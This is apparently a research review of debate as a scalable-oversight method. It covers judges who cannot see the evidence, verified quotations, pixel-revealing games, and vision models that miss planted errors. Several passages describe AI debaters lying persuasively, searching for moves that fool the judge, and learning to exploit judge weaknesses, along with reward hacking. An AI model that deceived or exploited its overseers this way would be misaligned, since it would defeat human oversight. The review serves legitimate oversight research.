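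Other recent systems use debate to improve answers and don't test a judge that cannot see the evidence. In *iMAD* (2025), the judge receives the image along with the arguments. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) has some models propose solutions and others check them, then combines the answers according to how reliable each model appears. It was 2% to 7% more accurate than earlier debate methods. This weighting uses differences in the models' reliability, information the text-only judge did not have.

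Results on text tasks are mixed. Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own positions on coding and reasoning problems, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this more likely. Both debaters were wrong in roughly one in six of the debates about images, so a text-only judge could have the same problem there.

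*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports better results on code, logic and math. Debate helped most combinations of debater and judge, though not the weakest. It reduced misses without increasing false alarms, so it did more than make the judge suspicious. The critic could point to something concrete, such as an inconsistency in a grid or a test case that might break a program. A text-only judge can work through a test case itself but can't check a claim about a socket in a photograph.

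## Debates in which the judge can check a piece of the evidence

The judge could quickly settle the argument over the socket if they could look at one patch of the kitchen wall. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. They tried it in an early experiment, a game about handwritten digits, which gave the judge a similar way to check the evidence.

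### A few true pixels

Two debating programs saw a picture of a white digit on a black background. Each named a digit, and one of them was always lying. They then took turns revealing one lit pixel at a time, four or six in total, to a judge that had not seen the picture. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random lit pixels.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
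|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The middle column of results gives the fairest comparison with having no debate, because the judge still had to choose among all ten digits. In the last column, the judge chose only between the two digits the debaters had named. But the honest debater's task there was also hard, because it got credit for a picture only if it could beat all nine possible lies. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance helped because the liar could no longer change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. A blind person can apply the same rule by getting a full answer from each describer before either hears the other's.

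These debaters, which were not language models, tried out thousands of continuations on the judge itself before each move, so the liar could find out what would fool it. The liar could choose which pixel to reveal, but it could not change the pixel's position or brightness. Otherwise, it could have drawn part of any digit. Irving and colleagues compare a debate without evidence the judge can check to arguing over whether a coin landed heads when nobody will ever uncover it.

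Even true pixels sometimes misled the judge. The liar found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Most of the strokes in a 5 also belong to an 8. The honest debater couldn't rule out the 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only lit pixels.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk to the judge and draw rectangles on a blank background, but each could reveal only one pixel per game. In their example, an honest debater says that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The debaters continue until they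 disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it.

Much of the benefit comes from the threat of a check. If one debater gives a false color for a pixel, the other can win by revealing the pixel to the judge, so a debater who leaves it hidden in effect accepts the claim. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal trials with people.

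### Quotations from a hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid a science-fiction story from the judge. For each question about the story, two AI debaters argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. When a debater quoted a passage, software checked whether those exact words appeared in the story and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

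| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, but debate also beat answering from the question alone by 28 points for both kinds of judge.

The quotations seem to have mattered more than the arguments. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate when they saw both, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. The arguments gave the dishonest debater a chance to explain the evidence away. The researchers point out that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

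Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the story. A character may be lying or joking, and the next sentence may reverse the meaning. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the usual cause was a weak case from the honest debater, often because it had quoted the wrong passages. AI judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

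Letting people question the debaters between rounds did not improve their accuracy as judges. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, by having each one generate several arguments and use the most convincing, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is a hopeful sign for training debaters to win, at least where the judge can verify quotations.

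*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate more widely, with nine sets of questions and four AI judges. In three of the sets, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. Every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with neither a debate nor the text. But all four did better still when they could read the text themselves.

In five other sets, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering these questions directly, and the weakest judge did worse with debate. Of 12 logic debates that the strongest judge got wrong, it got 11 wrong because of its own faulty logic. The losing debater often pointed out the flaw in the other's argument, but the judge failed to use this.

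The ninth set had college-level questions about images. The judge saw the images too, so this did not test whether it could judge evidence it couldn't see. The judge and debaters were the same model, the only one of the four that could process images. The judge's accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy when it answered directly. The paper suggests giving the debaters and the judge different kinds of evidence in future work, as the later debates with a text-only judge did. It also suggests that people overseeing very capable AI probably won't have anything as convenient as a quotation checker.

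All three studies are early. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, and none of the studies trained its debaters to win.

### Harder questions with nothing hidden

Three studies from 2026 used more recent models, but their judges could read everything the debaters could. The judges instead lacked knowledge or skill.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In a separate group that dealt with a consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

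The debate percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct choices by 92 people. Guessing would give about 46, so these people started below chance and finished only a little above it. A debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The result from another group is more reassuring, because its members began at 52% and reached 63% after reading a debate, though this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their accuracy did not improve further when they then discussed the debate together.

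The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Many of the AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from training, so debate could add little to what they knew and could still lower their accuracy.

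*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* asks whether debate could produce the right-or-wrong labels that developers use as rewards in training. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a puzzle made of colored grids. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct.

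In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims.

In the three successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict in a debate had worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of cases. In the other two pairings, they had done so in 61% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 53% with one. These judges treated the critic's statements as testimony to summarize. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

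This study produced labels but did not train a model on them. Carro and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, debate reduced reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly). In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with collaborative discussion. It uses 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level text question and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer. In the discussions, the models looked for the specific premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after the discussions and 49.2%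 after the debates.

In each debate, one of the two models was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. These debates therefore did not help the judges on average. But always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than the collaborative method.

Collaboration also has a drawback for a judge who can't see the evidence. The two models ended in agreement in all but about a dozen cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they had agreed on. So nearly all its errors were false answers that both models had come to support. If two describers settled their differences in private, a blind person would hear one confident description and no sign of a dispute. The person would do better to also hear the original answers and the crux, which is the point most worth checking.

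| Study | What the judge lacked | What it could check | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | The picture | Revealed pixels | Large gain |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Verified quotations | Large gain |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | A text in three sets, usually ability in the rest | Verified quotations, or the whole question | Gain with hidden texts, little or none elsewhere |
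| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge | The reasoning, but few of the facts | Gain for people, mixed for AI |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Ability | The whole problem and solution | Gain in three of five pairings |
| Jiang and colleagues | Ability | The whole question | None on average |

A text-only judge of an image debate, by contrast, has neither the picture nor a verified piece of it.

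### People and AI models as judges

These studies also bear on whether findings about blind people carry over to AI judges. In the hidden-story experiment, people and AI judges gained equally from debate. The title of the study by Carro and colleagues suggests that the findings don't carry over, but its AI judges had probably been trained on many of the facts. Neither a blind person nor a text-only model has any prior knowledge of what is in a stranger's photograph, so the hidden-story experiment is a closer match.

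People judged more accurately than AI judges with every method. After debates, people tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified, while AI judges were overconfident. People were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts on static debates, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An AI judge's confidence would need separate testing before anyone used it to decide which verdicts to trust.

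Blind people also have things a text-only model usually lacks, such as an object in the hand, knowledge of their own kitchen and memories of an app's past mistakes. None of these studies set out to recruit blind people, so it is still unknown how well they would judge a debate about a picture.

### What could serve as a quotation from a picture

Software can verify a quotation by matching its words against the source text, without knowing what they mean. It can't check a claim about a photograph, such as "the kettle is unplugged", in this way because the sentence doesn't appear in the photograph. Someone has to interpret the picture, and if the debater does that, the judge must again trust the debater.

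| Possible check | Who or what supplies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A crop | Software that cuts an area from the original file | A judge without sight needs someone to interpret it |
| A measurement | A program that reports a color, a length or a barcode | It answers only narrow questions |
| A new photo | The person with the object | A model may misread it in the same way |
| Touch | The person's own hands | It needs the object and can't read flat print |

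Each of these checks needs a channel the debater doesn't control. A debater who supplies a crop could edit it or take it from another picture, so the software should cut it from the judge's own copy of the file. A debater who runs a measuring program and reports the result is only making another claim, so the program has to send its result straight to the judge.

For a text-only model, measurements are the most promising of the four, because the result can be a number or a word. If a debater says that a red light is on at a certain spot, a program can report the colors there. A barcode is even better when the photograph includes one. It can distinguish Diet Coke from Coca-Cola, which touch can't, and its last digit is a check digit that catches most misreadings.

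A crop is harder to use for a judge who cannot see it. Another vision-language model could describe the crop without knowing what either debater had said, but it may make the same errors as the debaters. A blind person can also ask a sighted friend about the crop, which takes less of the friend's time than a debate about the whole picture and exposes less private information.

When a blind person has the object at hand, a debate could help them find the one detail worth checking by touch or with new photographs.

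### One can in dispute

Irving and colleagues describe a way to reduce a large dispute to one small check. Suppose two debaters disagree about how many primes there are below a very large number. Both give a count for each half of the range. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half in the same way and continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

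The same method works for counting objects in a picture, which vision-language models often get wrong. In an invented example, a blind person photographs a drawer of cans from above. One debater, Ana, correctly counts 23 cans, and the other, Ben, counts 24. At each step, they divide the disputed part of the picture in two, and both give a count for each half.

| Part in dispute | Ana's count | Ben's count |
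|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 23 | 24 |
| One half | 12 | 13 |
| One quarter | 6 | 7 |
| One eighth | 3 | 4 |
| One sixteenth | 1 | 2 |
| One thirty-second | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check that the counts on the two sides add up to the previous count. After five divisions, the dispute is over whether one small area near the front right corner of the drawer contains a can. The blind person reaches in and finds an empty space. The judge now knows that Ben's count is wrong, without having seen the picture or counted the other cans.

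Ana could still be wrong. If both debaters overlooked the same can, they agreed about that part of the drawer and nobody checked it. The method also depends on each debater sticking to the counts it gives, just as the digit game worked best when the liar had to name a digit in advance.

Now suppose the blind person is away from home and has only the photograph, and Ben may choose one crop of it to send to a sighted friend. Ben picks the disputed area, where the curved edge of a can extends in from the next square. The friend sees a metal rim and reports a can. The crop is genuine and the report is reasonable, but both debaters have already counted that can in the next square.

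Ben could probably find a stray rim somewhere in almost any crowded drawer, whether or not his count was right, so the judge learns very little from seeing one. A crop from a place that Ben did not choose would be better evidence. It would also help to fix a rule in advance that a can belongs to the area containing the center of its lid. The simplest remedy is to let Ana send a crop too. She would choose the neighboring area, where the judge would see the rest of the same can.

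### AI judges that can see the picture

An AI judge that can process images could look at the crop or the whole picture, but it may not use the picture well. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in good answers to questions about images. An altered answer might say that a book was on top of a table when it was underneath, or mention a statue in a park that had none. The judges were four leading models from earlier in 2026, made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba.

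When a judge scored one answer at a time with simple instructions, 32% to 44% of the planted errors left the score unchanged, depending on the model. When given the correct and altered answers side by side, it failed to prefer the correct one in only 13% to 23% of cases. This is some support for debate, which also puts two accounts side by side. More reasoning did not consistently help. Judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation but did not lower the score.

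The researchers also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases. With simple instructions, the score changed for 56% to 68% of the answers with a real error and for 50% to 57% of those with a harmless change. These figures count any change, up or down, so they aren't exact rates of misses and false alarms. Still, scores changed only slightly more often when the answer had a real error, which makes them look even less useful. Side-by-side comparison had a similar weakness, because judges usually preferred one answer even when the two were equally good.

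Khanbayov and Kurban gave nine judges pictures and had them score a true explanation of each picture and a copy of that explanation with one false visual detail. A judge without the picture would score the true explanation higher at most half the time. Averaged over four sets of questions, the nine judges scored it higher 48% to 87% of the time. Two averaged 50% or less, so on this measure seeing the picture helped them little or not at all.

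The researchers then edited the picture to make the false detail true, without changing the text. For example, if the explanation had wrongly called a blue bar green, they would turn the bar green. A judge that relied on the picture should change its verdict. The score for this test is the rate at which verdicts changed after these edits, minus the rate at which they changed after a re-encoding that left the content the same. Average scores ranged from about 0 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most recent of the nine models.

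A judge that scores low on the editing test may still be using the pictures. On one set of 22 questions, Llama 3.2 Vision detected the false detail every time with the original pictures but scored 0 when the researchers edited them. The edits may have been too slight for it to notice, or it may have noticed them and still relied on what it expected to see. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting both tests together. The detection test is also closer to a debate judge's task, because it uses the original picture. Anyone planning such a debate could run it first with crops whose contents they already know.
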